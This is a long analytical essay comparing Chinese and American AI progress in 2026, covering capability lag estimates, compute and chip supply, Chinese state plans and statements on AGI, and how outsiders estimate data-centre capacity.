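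To combine such results, CAISI (2026) used a method psychologists developed to compare students who sit different exams. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ turns any number into a probability. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance with easier tasks. CAISI found the values that best fitted all the results, giving equal weight to mathematics, science, software engineering, hacking and abstract reasoning. On this scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. That gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

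CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, so it put the lag at eight months. In DeepSeek's own published test results, the model looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. Some accounts put V4's lag at three to six months.

CAISI's figure is more credible. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used questions that DeepSeek could not have found online and trained on. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, which makes it less likely that it set the model up badly. But DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst at hacking, abstract reasoning and one private programming test, so an evaluator who gave more weight to mathematics and science would have found a smaller lag.

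The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that AISI ran 70 tests of narrow hacking skills and placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5 and a model that Anthropic released three months after GPT-5. Across all the recent open-weight models it tested, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer in exercises where a model had to carry out a long attack by itself.

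The widely repeated estimate that the United States leads by six to nine months comes from a podcast, though people sometimes describe it as a Stanford panel's finding. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, recorded at Stanford in summer 2026, the host asked two company officials how far ahead the United States was. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said six to nine months, and thought the lead would be nearer 18 months if Chinese companies did not train on the outputs of American models. Sasha Baker of OpenAI guessed around six. Both know the leading American models well, including some that outsiders have not seen, but they gave no data. Chhabra was also arguing for export controls and for action against that kind of copying, and his case is stronger if the lead is valuable but under threat.

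### Kimi K3 and the second half of 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model to date. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) illustrates the reaction. On Arena, a site that ranks models by asking people which answer they prefer, K3 ranked first for building the visible parts of websites. In Arena's general ranking it finished above Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best model until June. By Epoch's rule, a model that beats everything released before June is only a few weeks behind in July. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, in Flanders-China's trade newsletter, put the gap at a couple of weeks.

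K3 looked much weaker on other tests. According to The Decoder, it solved about 39 percent of the problems on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. Moonshot's own choice of tests was more favourable to K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 results that the company had published and found that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 but Anthropic's newer Fable 5 on only 12.

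The British and American institutes then jointly tested K3's hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never took control of the target program, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. K3 still completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with seven times for the best American model. The institutes did not estimate K3's lag in months, and they based their general score for its hacking ability on a single test.

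The blogger thezvi weighed this kind of mixed evidence in *On Kimi K3* and judged K3 to be at least four months behind overall, and more probably six. That seems about right, since K3 matched the newest American models on a few popular tasks but was far behind on some of the hardest.

DeepSeek released its next flagship, V4.1 Flash, in September. It scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a general test, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. A Bloomberg analyst cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 said this cut the gap between the countries' best models to 3 percent, from 15 percent early in the year (*DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%*, 2026). But only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Converting the 3 percent difference in scores into months would require knowing when American models first reached 81. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, thought early outside evidence showed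 a model that was very good for its price more than one that was clearly the most capable.

By the end of November, opinion had shifted again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, problems with Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

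The table puts the main estimates side by side.

| Lag in months | Source | Period | What was compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Flanders-China | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the newest public American models |
| About 2 | DeepSeek's tests, as read by CAISI | April 2026 | V4 Pro and American models, on tests DeepSeek chose |
| 2–3 | Graylin | Spring 2026 | Not specified |
| 4 (average) | Edwards and Emberson | January–May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models |
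| 4–7 | AISI, reported by Clark | Mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models, on hacking only |
| 7 (average) | Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and best American models |
| About 8 | CAISI | April 2026 | V4 Pro and American models, in five fields |
| 6–9 | Chhabra, on the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast | Summer 2026 | Expert judgement |
| Up to 9 | Ahmed | November 2026 | A forecast |

Most estimates of the gap for 2026 based on independent tests fall between four and eight months. Several compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but this makes little difference because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. No test-based estimate includes unreleased models.

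### Chips, data centres and money

Analysts usually count computing power in "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide the number of simple operations a chip can do per second by the number that Nvidia's H100 can do. This lets them compare different chips, but it ignores memory, networking and software, which are weak points for Chinese chips.

One of China's largest AI data centres is a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power and a cost of $6.4 billion. The estimates draw on satellite photographs, company statements and the efficiency of Huawei's chips. In the photographs, the rooftop cooling equipment shows roughly how much power a building can use, and blurred colours on the fans show that they are spinning, so the building is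 probably in operation. Epoch expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Epoch estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that this was about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 must therefore have well over a million H100-equivalents.

That deficit corresponds to a lag of about two years. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in the world in August 2024 was a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached that size in August 2026. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024, so a lag of about two years can produce a deficit of fourteen to one.

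Comparing single sites may exaggerate the national difference, because a country can spread its chips across many sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems worldwide, found that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance and China 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. China is also trying to link its sites. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a network joining 40 cities that supposedly works almost as well as a single data centre. Even if that is true, the network only makes better use of the chips China already has.

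China is further behind in making its own chips than in data centres. Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But by then Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory should have grown from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that Nvidia will produce roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028.

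The Council on Foreign Relations similarly estimated that Huawei could increase its production a hundredfold by 2027 and still make less than half as much as Nvidia. The research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about how many Huawei processors China's factories could make, but processors are of little use without the memory.

China's share of the world's computing power is much larger than its share of chip production because it has been buying Nvidia chips for years, and its companies also rent others abroad. Future sales could therefore quickly increase China's computing power. CFR calculated that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chip production could provide until at least 2028. But in the spring of 2026, Graylin wrote that China had apparently not bought any.

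Spending differs by about the same factor as the largest data centres. Graylin says American technology companies have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI infrastructure for 2025 to 2027. Introl cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Chinese internet companies would spend $70 billion on data centres in 2026. The two figures aren't quite comparable, and the Chinese one leaves out Huawei and the state, so the real ratio is probably smaller than eleven to one. China's advantage is in electricity. Chhabra says it is adding seven or eight times as much generating capacity as the United States, so a shortage of power is unlikely to limit its data centres.

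### How a small lag and a large deficit can both be true

Training one good model takes only a small share of a country's computing power, which helps explain how China could be only about six months behind the US with so much less of it. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which it released in November 2025. A site with Horinger's capacity could perform that many operations in a day or two, even at less than half its theoretical speed.

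American companies have used far more computing power to get modestly better results. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's xAI in July 2025, took about 120 times as much computing power to train as the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, yet it scored only 2.4 points more on the index. Grok 4 may be an extreme case. By Epoch's estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5 took only about 16 times as much as Kimi and scored five points more. Epoch labels both American figures speculative, but even if they are several times too high, Kimi took much less computing power to train.

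Chinese engineers deserve some of the credit for this, but followers also have an easier job. They can see which methods worked without running all the experiments that failed, and they can train on the leader's outputs. Methods also improve over time, so a model that arrives six months later should need less computing power than the one it matches.

Chinese companies feel the shortage most when they try to serve customers, run many experiments at once or train a much larger model than before. Chhabra pointed out that the developers of Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had trouble meeting demand soon after release. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei's chips delayed training of a DeepSeek model. Epoch AI blames poor software for much of the difficulty, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. These problems don't necessarily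 affect a model's score on a test that one evaluator runs for a few days.

The shortage could still lengthen the lag later. The largest American sites are new, and companies may not yet have released the models they will train there. If progress comes to require training runs on a million H100-equivalents, Chinese laboratories will not be able to keep up by using fewer chips more efficiently. Ahmed's report suggests that this may have begun, but observers have predicted it before, and the measured lags have moved in different directions. The lag AISI measured on hacking tests shortened between 2025 and the middle of 2026, while Epoch's average lag for open models rose from three months to four.

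How a slowdown by American companies would affect their lead depends on both the current lag and how much Chinese progress relies on American models. If American companies paused for six months and Chinese ones kept their usual pace, a six-month lead would disappear. But tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that Chinese companies might slow down too. Some of their progress comes from their own researchers, chips and data, and some comes from American models and chips. The part that comes from American models would slow if those models stopped improving. Nobody has measured the two parts well. Chhabra's claim that the lead would be 18 months without copying implies that the American part is large, but it's a guess by an interested party.

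### Lag estimates and missile forecasts

Estimates of China's lag range from two months to eight or nine, a factor of about four, excluding the headline about a couple of weeks. The missile forecasts were wrong by a much larger factor. In February 1960, US intelligence agencies predicted at least 35 times as many Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1961 as the Soviet Union actually had by then.

The factor of four measures disagreement between estimates of Chinese AI, while the factor of 35 measures the error in a forecast, so comparing them doesn't establish that analysts of Chinese AI are doing far better. Analysts can agree closely and all be wrong. Even the Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was well inside the other agencies' range. The three rival forecasts of August 1960 for mid-1963 differed by a factor of three and a half, about the same as the spread in AI estimates today, and all three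 were more than twice the later total.

The AI estimates have better evidence behind them. The agencies were forecasting a missile force when they had not positively identified a single operational launch site. CAISI and Epoch mostly measure models that already exist, and anyone with enough hardware can download many of the Chinese ones and repeat the tests. Predictions of when China will catch up, or how many chips it will make in 2028, are more like the missile forecasts, and it is too early to know how good they are.

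Months are also a less stable unit than missiles, because AI now improves more in a month than it used to, whereas a launcher was worth about as much in 1963 as in 1961. On Epoch's index, models that reason step by step have improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not. A seven-month lag equals about eight points at the faster rate and three and a half at the slower one, so China could fall further behind in ability while its lag in months stayed the same.

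If Aschenbrenner is right that AI will soon speed up its own development, misjudging China's position by six months could be as serious as miscounting missiles by the hundreds. But if Graylin is right that competitors copy every advance and that armies take a year to adopt a new model, it would matter little whether the true lag was two months or eight.

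## What China's plans, spending and statements show about its aims

People who say that China is racing to AGI may mean that Chinese companies want to build it, that the Chinese government wants the country to lead the world in AI, or that the government is trying to reach AGI before the United States because it expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage. The AGI race claim depends on the last of these, which is the strongest. There is good public evidence for the first two, but very little for the third.

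### What the companies want

Chinese AI founders have stated their goals openly. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said "Our destination is AGI". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, has described research on superintelligence and an "aim to lead the world". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only thing worth working on for the next ten years. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (April 2025) collects these statements in a staged debate between someone who believes China is racing to build AGI and a sceptic.

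The most specific statements came from Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. Early in 2025 he said that the company's ultimate goal was AGI, which he defined as AI that could do more than 80 percent of what humans can. He argued that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up about half of the world's GDP. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and had made superintelligence the ultimate goal, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*.

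Talk like this helps attract investors and researchers, so it doesn't prove what a company will do. But Alibaba also promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than its total capital spending in the previous ten. Some of that will serve ordinary cloud customers. Other companies were less keen. Robin Li of Baidu said the best AI was still far from AGI, and the start-up 01.AI backed away from building its own foundation models.

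By November 2026 the discussion had moved on to AI that improves itself. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Wu's and Tang's statements don't fit that impression well, but the distinction between AGI and superintelligence is useful because the argument for a decisive advantage depends mostly on what happens after AGI. When Wu explained why AGI was worth having, he talked about the size of the market.

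Several leading Chinese companies want AGI and have said so. Their government does not necessarily share that goal, just as the US government does not necessarily share OpenAI's.

### The 2017 plan and the word for AGI

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan's opening lines, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), called for China to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and aimed to use it to strengthen national defence. Its goals were for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

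The Chinese state openly wanted to lead in AI, but the State Council measured success largely by the size of the core AI industry, which was to reach 1 trillion yuan by 2030. In Obsolete, Lovely put that target at about $190 billion in 2024 money, a little above a market forecast of $155 billion for China in 2030 and below the forecast of $224 billion for the United States. Planners who expected AGI by 2030 would surely have aimed higher. But the State Council set the target five years before ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders expect now.

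The plan uses the Chinese phrase usually translated as AGI, 通用人工智能, once, in a list of research topics. High Capacity, a newsletter by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, translates the topic as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories", while DigiChina's translators wrote "data-driven common AI data models and theories".

Both translations are defensible. The last four characters mean artificial intelligence, and the first two, *tongyong*, mean general-purpose or in common use. The phrase can therefore refer to a machine with the general intelligence of a human or to software with many uses. In the 2017 plan, *tongyong* could even describe the mathematical models and not the AI. DigiChina's team included Triolo and Webster, who now doubt the race claim, but they translated the plan years before anyone was arguing about a Chinese race to AGI.

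Context sometimes shows what *tongyong* means. In June 2025 officials at the industry ministry discussed how to develop both *tongyong* models and models for particular industries, so the word clearly meant "not built for one industry". Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions in "general AI" in 2023 that were about practical applications, and translating the phrase as AGI would make them look like part of a race to superintelligence. But the same phrase is in the name of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu Songchun runs with support from the city and two national ministries. The institute's task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human, which is close to what Americans mean by AGI, and translating the phrase as "general-purpose AI" would hide that aim.

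Another passage of the 2017 plan is easier to read as a sign of interest in human-level AI. The State Council wanted research on systems that combine people and machines, and whose learning and reasoning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". This was one item in a long list that also included swarm intelligence and quantum computing. ChinaTalk's sceptic says that the government's AI "megaproject" of that period spent only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.

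### From ChatGPT to the Five-Year Plan

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, stressed the development of *tongyong* AI. According to ChinaTalk, China's top leaders had never used the phrase before. The timing suggests that they had at least heard of the American idea of AGI. But a couple of months later, an article in the party newspaper, People's Daily, explained what the Politburo had meant. It distinguished AI built for one task from AI that can do many, and said the second kind was still at an early stage.

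The industry ministry then made *tongyong* AI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. It described projects that would set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025. American companies were by then building clusters of about 100,000 chips.

Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. The Jamestown Foundation quotes him as urging his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The Chinese is milder, closer to "get in early and gain an edge". It has no word for "decisive", so the close resemblance to the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the translation. High Capacity points out that Xi did not mention AGI.

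That August the State Council issued its directive on the AI+ Initiative, the government's main programme for putting AI to use. It covers science, industry, consumption, public services and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Officials are to promote AI agents, models for scientific research and companies built around AI. The directive does not refer to AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. China's planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those inventions changed the balance of power between countries over decades, and the countries that used them widely gained the most.

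The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). Half a sentence covers AGI. After encouraging innovation in agents, robots and other areas, the drafters called on the country to "explore development paths" for *tongyong* AI. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the Chinese sentence, and commenters there argued about whether *tongyong* AI should be translated as AGI.

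Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's mention of AGI the first explicit reference to it in a major Chinese national policy document. The same Chinese characters appeared in the 2017 plan, but as part of a research topic's name. The 2026 plan uses them for something the country should find a way to develop, which is a firmer but still small commitment.

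Trivium China, a consultancy, reads the word "explore" as a sign that China's government doubts that building ever larger models is the only way to more general AI. Measures that the city of Beijing issued in 2023 support this reading. They used nearly the same words, calling for "exploring new paths" to general AI through brain-inspired systems and AI with a physical body. If the national planners meant the same thing, they were asking for research into alternatives to the main American approach. The writer Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum that the government's 2026 work report, which sets its priorities for the year, did not mention AGI.

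The plan does express rivalry, with talk of winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". Chorzempa finds this language strikingly similar to that of the Trump administration's AI plan. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China will use "extraordinary measures" to support its bid to lead in AI and other fields. According to Trivium China, the measures are meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and the fields that need breakthroughs include chips, machine tools and basic software. That list does not include AI models, although they need the chips.

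China also wants a leading part in deciding how other countries use AI. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi presented a new international AI organisation as a milestone. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the organisation had 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy, and aimed to help poorer countries build AI infrastructure and skills.

All this is strong evidence that the Chinese state seeks leadership in AI, and critics of the AGI race claim should not play it down. Rebecca Arcesati, of the German think tank MERICS, writes that party leaders regard AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, but that they want to build it into every part of the economy, society and government. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise finds that the Five-Year Plan puts wide practical use ahead of an exclusive focus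 on the frontier. A country could lead in the use of AI without ever having the world's most capable model.

### The Qiushi essay

The Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay in November 2026, days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The translation is again uncertain, because some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

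The essay makes it harder to argue that the ideas behind the AGI race are foreign to official Chinese thinking. Party officials have now read in their own journal that AI might advance explosively, which is also the starting point of Aschenbrenner's case for a race. ChinaTalk's believer had made the related point in 2025 that people who don't believe in transformative AI have no reason to fear it.

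But the danger in the Qiushi passage is that people will lose control of AI, not that China will lose to the United States. This fits with earlier official concerns. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of these risks. AI safety had entered a Five-Year Plan for the first time that March, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

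The essay is also not good evidence that Beijing has decided against racing. It did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but jacquesthibs found few details in China's short official record. A government can fear an intelligence explosion and still want to reach one first, as people in several American laboratories do.

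### The argument that Beijing wants AGI

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case that the Chinese state has adopted AGI as a goal. It argues that Beijing is pursuing general AI and wide practical use together because each helps the other. In its view, practical use brings in money and strengthens the party's claim to rule, while frontier research gives China a technology that no foreign government can cut off.

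CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* makes a similar argument about state-backed projects there. Its analysts think that exposing AI to real-world problems supports "China's march to general AI". If they are right, AI in factories could supply experience that a more general system needs, and critics are wrong to treat it as the alternative to AGI. Zhu's belief that AGI will need a body also supports this view. This is a good reason not to infer from the AI+ Initiative alone that China lacks interest in AGI.

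Jamestown's best evidence is local. Besides the city of Beijing's measures, Jamestown cites a Shanghai programme from April 2025 that divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national body, also set up a centre for AGI software in 2024.

The case is weaker on national policy. None of the passages that Jamestown quotes from the AI+ directive contains the Chinese phrase for AGI. Jamestown counts agents and foundation models as "AGI-adjacent" and concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a national benchmark. By that standard, almost any government with a policy on modern AI would count as pursuing AGI. Jamestown also says that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the phrase, but a few paragraphs earlier it quotes the phrase from the 2017 plan.

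Jamestown's summary calls AGI a "top-priority project", but its conclusion is more modest. It says that China's pursuit of AGI is not a moonshot and that success would narrow the gap with American companies. The evidence supports something like this more modest view. Parts of the Chinese state pay for research on human-like AI, and China's leaders would probably be glad to have AGI eventually. But they could want that, and want to be independent of foreigners when AGI arrives, without trying to get it first.

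### Money, computing power and controls

ChinaTalk concluded in April 2025 that its sceptic had the better case. For that verdict to change, it said, the government or major investors would have to start "radically centralizing resources" while changing their public tone. The tone has changed somewhat, with the new line in the Five-Year Plan and the Qiushi essay, but the evidence on resources is more mixed.

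Steve Hsu reported from Shanghai and Beijing in 2024 that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project. Hsu described a scientific culture that rewarded safe, easily cited work and discouraged daring research, though the same scientists could do excellent follow-up work once the government gave them a clear target and told them to pursue it. Hsu attributed the relaxed attitude to American progress partly to "quiet confidence". Gwern's summary was that China would be BYD, the Chinese maker of cheap electric cars, to America's Tesla.

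That attitude fits poorly with the "first-mover advantage" of the 2017 plan. On this point Hsu's report is probably the better guide to 2024, because he heard what investors and officials were willing to pay for, while the State Council was describing what it hoped for. Some of his report is now out of date. Within weeks of R1's success, Liang had met both Xi and the premier, Li Qiang, and Alibaba's spending plan followed soon afterwards.

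State-directed finance has grown too. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, about $28 billion a year, through loans, equity, bonds, insurance and leasing. Its chairman said that large AI models were shaping the global political and economic order, and Zhipu's chief executive helped chair the launch. But the money was for the whole AI industry, including chips, robots, biomanufacturing and new materials. In 2026 major Chinese banks increased their lending to technology companies, and Triolo reports in the DigiChina forum that some were aiming for growth of around 30 percent.

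Much of this support steers companies without telling them what to build. Charles Sun of Yale describes a proposed 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and electricity subsidies that have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres that use Chinese chips. These policies would make equal sense for a government that wanted AGI first and for one worried about American sanctions, so they are weak evidence for either motive. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the developers' focus on "other axes of progress" both to the limits on what they can buy and to Beijing's policies.

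Computing power is a better test, because the main American route to AGI needs a great deal of it in one place. The Five-Year Plan calls for national computing hubs and for exploring "ultra-large" clusters, which could be the start of the centralisation that critics say is missing. The plan also promotes a national computing network, for which Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China gives a more ordinary explanation. Local governments have built data centres with little regard for demand, and the network would send work to those with spare capacity. State companies and government agencies have also tended to run their own small data centres instead of renting from large cloud providers. Schaefer cites a state-backed think tank that puts the rate of cloud use in China at about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States.

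In ChinaTalk's debate, the believer blamed American export controls for China's lack of giant clusters. The sceptic replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them across small sites. The sceptic's argument seems stronger, though chips of different makes are hard to combine in one training run. China's leaders could probably have had one huge cluster in 2024 if they had badly wanted it. In May 2026 Transformer reported that there was still no concerted move to centralise computing power.

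Beijing has begun to guard its AI industry more closely. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that officials have advised Chinese AI leaders against travelling to the United States. The government could be protecting the secrets of an AGI project, or it could fear losing talented people or seeing them arrested, as Canada arrested a Huawei executive at America's request in 2018.

The draft export controls of 16 October 2026 are more informative because they show what Beijing wants to keep and is willing to share. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad. But the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, would simplify licensing for open-source exports,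 and would let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps.

A government that expected its best models to bring it a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let companies publish them. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society in July that they were under no pressure to stop publishing, although the press was already reporting that Beijing might restrict exports. Open release could still be part of a longer competition, because it weakens American companies' business and Beijing could end it once Chinese models became good enough to be worth hiding. The October draft would give officials some of the legal tools to end it.

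Rendall and colleagues wrote in the same month that neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology had reached the level of the nuclear arms race. They also applied the test to Washington, noting that it has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200. By this standard the United States is not consistently racing either. But governments often want incompatible things, so a mixed record does not rule out a race.

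No direct public evidence supports the claim that the Chinese state is racing for a decisive advantage. No known official document describes AGI as a prize for whoever gets there first, and no known programme seems large or concentrated enough for a serious attempt. At the end of 2026 the claim is more likely false than true, but this conclusion is less secure than it was in 2024, when Hsu could find almost nobody in China who cared.

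### What silence can and cannot prove

A government's silence about a race is evidence against one only to the extent that a racing government would have been likely to speak. Suppose a government with no interest in a race would leave it out of its plans 90% of the time, and a racing government would do so 50% of the time. Silence would then multiply the odds that there is no race by only 1.8. If a racing government would almost always keep quiet, for example to keep the race secret, silence is almost no evidence against a race.

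A government racing to build AGI could hide some kinds of effort more easily than others. Five-Year Plans are instructions as well as publicity. AI Safety in China notes that they set priorities and shape the incentives of officials throughout the bureaucracy. If Beijing wanted provinces, banks and companies to mobilise for AGI, it would have to tell a great many people, and some of those instructions would appear in public documents. The absence of such instructions is therefore fairly good evidence against a national mobilisation. It is much weaker evidence against a small military programme, and it can't rule out a private decision that a few leaders have made but not yet acted on.

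Chinese officials have published a call for first-mover advantage, a target date for becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation, and a five-year plan full of military metaphors. ChinaTalk's believer suspects that officials play down the competition to avoid frightening Washington, but if they were hiding an interest in AGI for that reason, they would probably have left these statements out.

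Chinese laboratories are still publishing their models and methods. If the best of them stopped without a commercial reason, outsiders would have some cause to think that Beijing's aims had changed. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov made a similar inference in 1942, when he suspected that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from their journals.

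Even a plan that states China's real aims can go out of date quickly. Trivium China was impressed that agentic AI, which had become popular only a few months earlier, was already in the Five-Year Plan in March 2026. Officials who can adopt a new idea that fast could also adopt the American view of AGI well before the plan ends in 2030.

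## How much outsiders can see, compared with the 1950s

Outsiders can check a good deal of what China has built, though Beijing's aims may stay in doubt for years. Anyone studying Chinese AI has more information than American agencies had when they forecast Soviet missile numbers in 1960, but an AI model's ability is much harder to define than a missile launcher.

| | Soviet missiles, 1957–61 | Chinese AI, 2026 |
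|---|---|---|
| What observers count | Launchers, each worth about the same | Test scores, chips and electrical power |
| Who can observe it | A few officials cleared to see secret photographs | Anyone, for published models and large buildings; companies and governments for much of the rest |
| Which way observers lean | Air Force high, Army and Navy low | Chinese developers gain by looking strong; American ones gain both from having a lead and from seeming likely to lose it |
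| Time to correct an error | Almost four years | Days or weeks for a published model, months for a data centre, no known limit for a secret model |

### What a download shows

Anyone with enough hardware can download and test most of the leading Chinese models, whereas Americans in 1960 could not get Soviet missiles to test.

Missy Cummings's warning about faked AI ability applies less to models whose parameters are published, because outsiders can test them on problems the developer has never seen. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that cited the warning in 2022 added that software may be harder to verify than traditional weapons, and quoted Cummings's view that a reputation for AI prowess may matter as much as the real thing. These concerns still apply to staged demonstrations, military systems and models that nobody outside the company has used, where faking would make China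 look stronger than it is.

Downloading a model does not show how many chips its developer used, what those chips cost or where the training data came from. In January 2025, people could run DeepSeek's R1 themselves and still badly misjudge what it had cost to make.

Developers can also tune a model for a well-known test by training it on similar questions, or on the questions themselves. The model then looks better than it is. Tuning may partly explain why DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked two months behind on the company's own choice of tests and eight months behind on those run by CAISI, the US government's testing office. American companies have the same incentive, so tuning makes China look closer only if Chinese companies do more of it.

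Private tests can solve most of that problem, but they can't supply a common unit for measuring AI capabilities. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of its capabilities are often inaccurate. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a Stanford report that put the gap between the top American and Chinese models on Arena at 2.7 percent, down from 17 percent in 2023. CAISI found a much wider gap that same spring, but it tested the models on difficult problems, while Arena records people's preferences. The lack of a common unit doesn't consistently make China look stronger or weaker, but it lets people find a credible figure to support either a small gap or a large one.

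### How analysts estimate a data centre's computing power

Chips are easier to count than AI ability is to measure, and analysts can estimate how many chips a building holds without going inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the general procedure, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies a version of it to Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

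1. **Find the site.** Analysts start with news reports, company statements and public records. In satellite pictures they look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three.
2. **Pick out the AI buildings.** Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. AI chips produce far more heat than ordinary servers, and one zone had few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye left it out. Four buildings remained.
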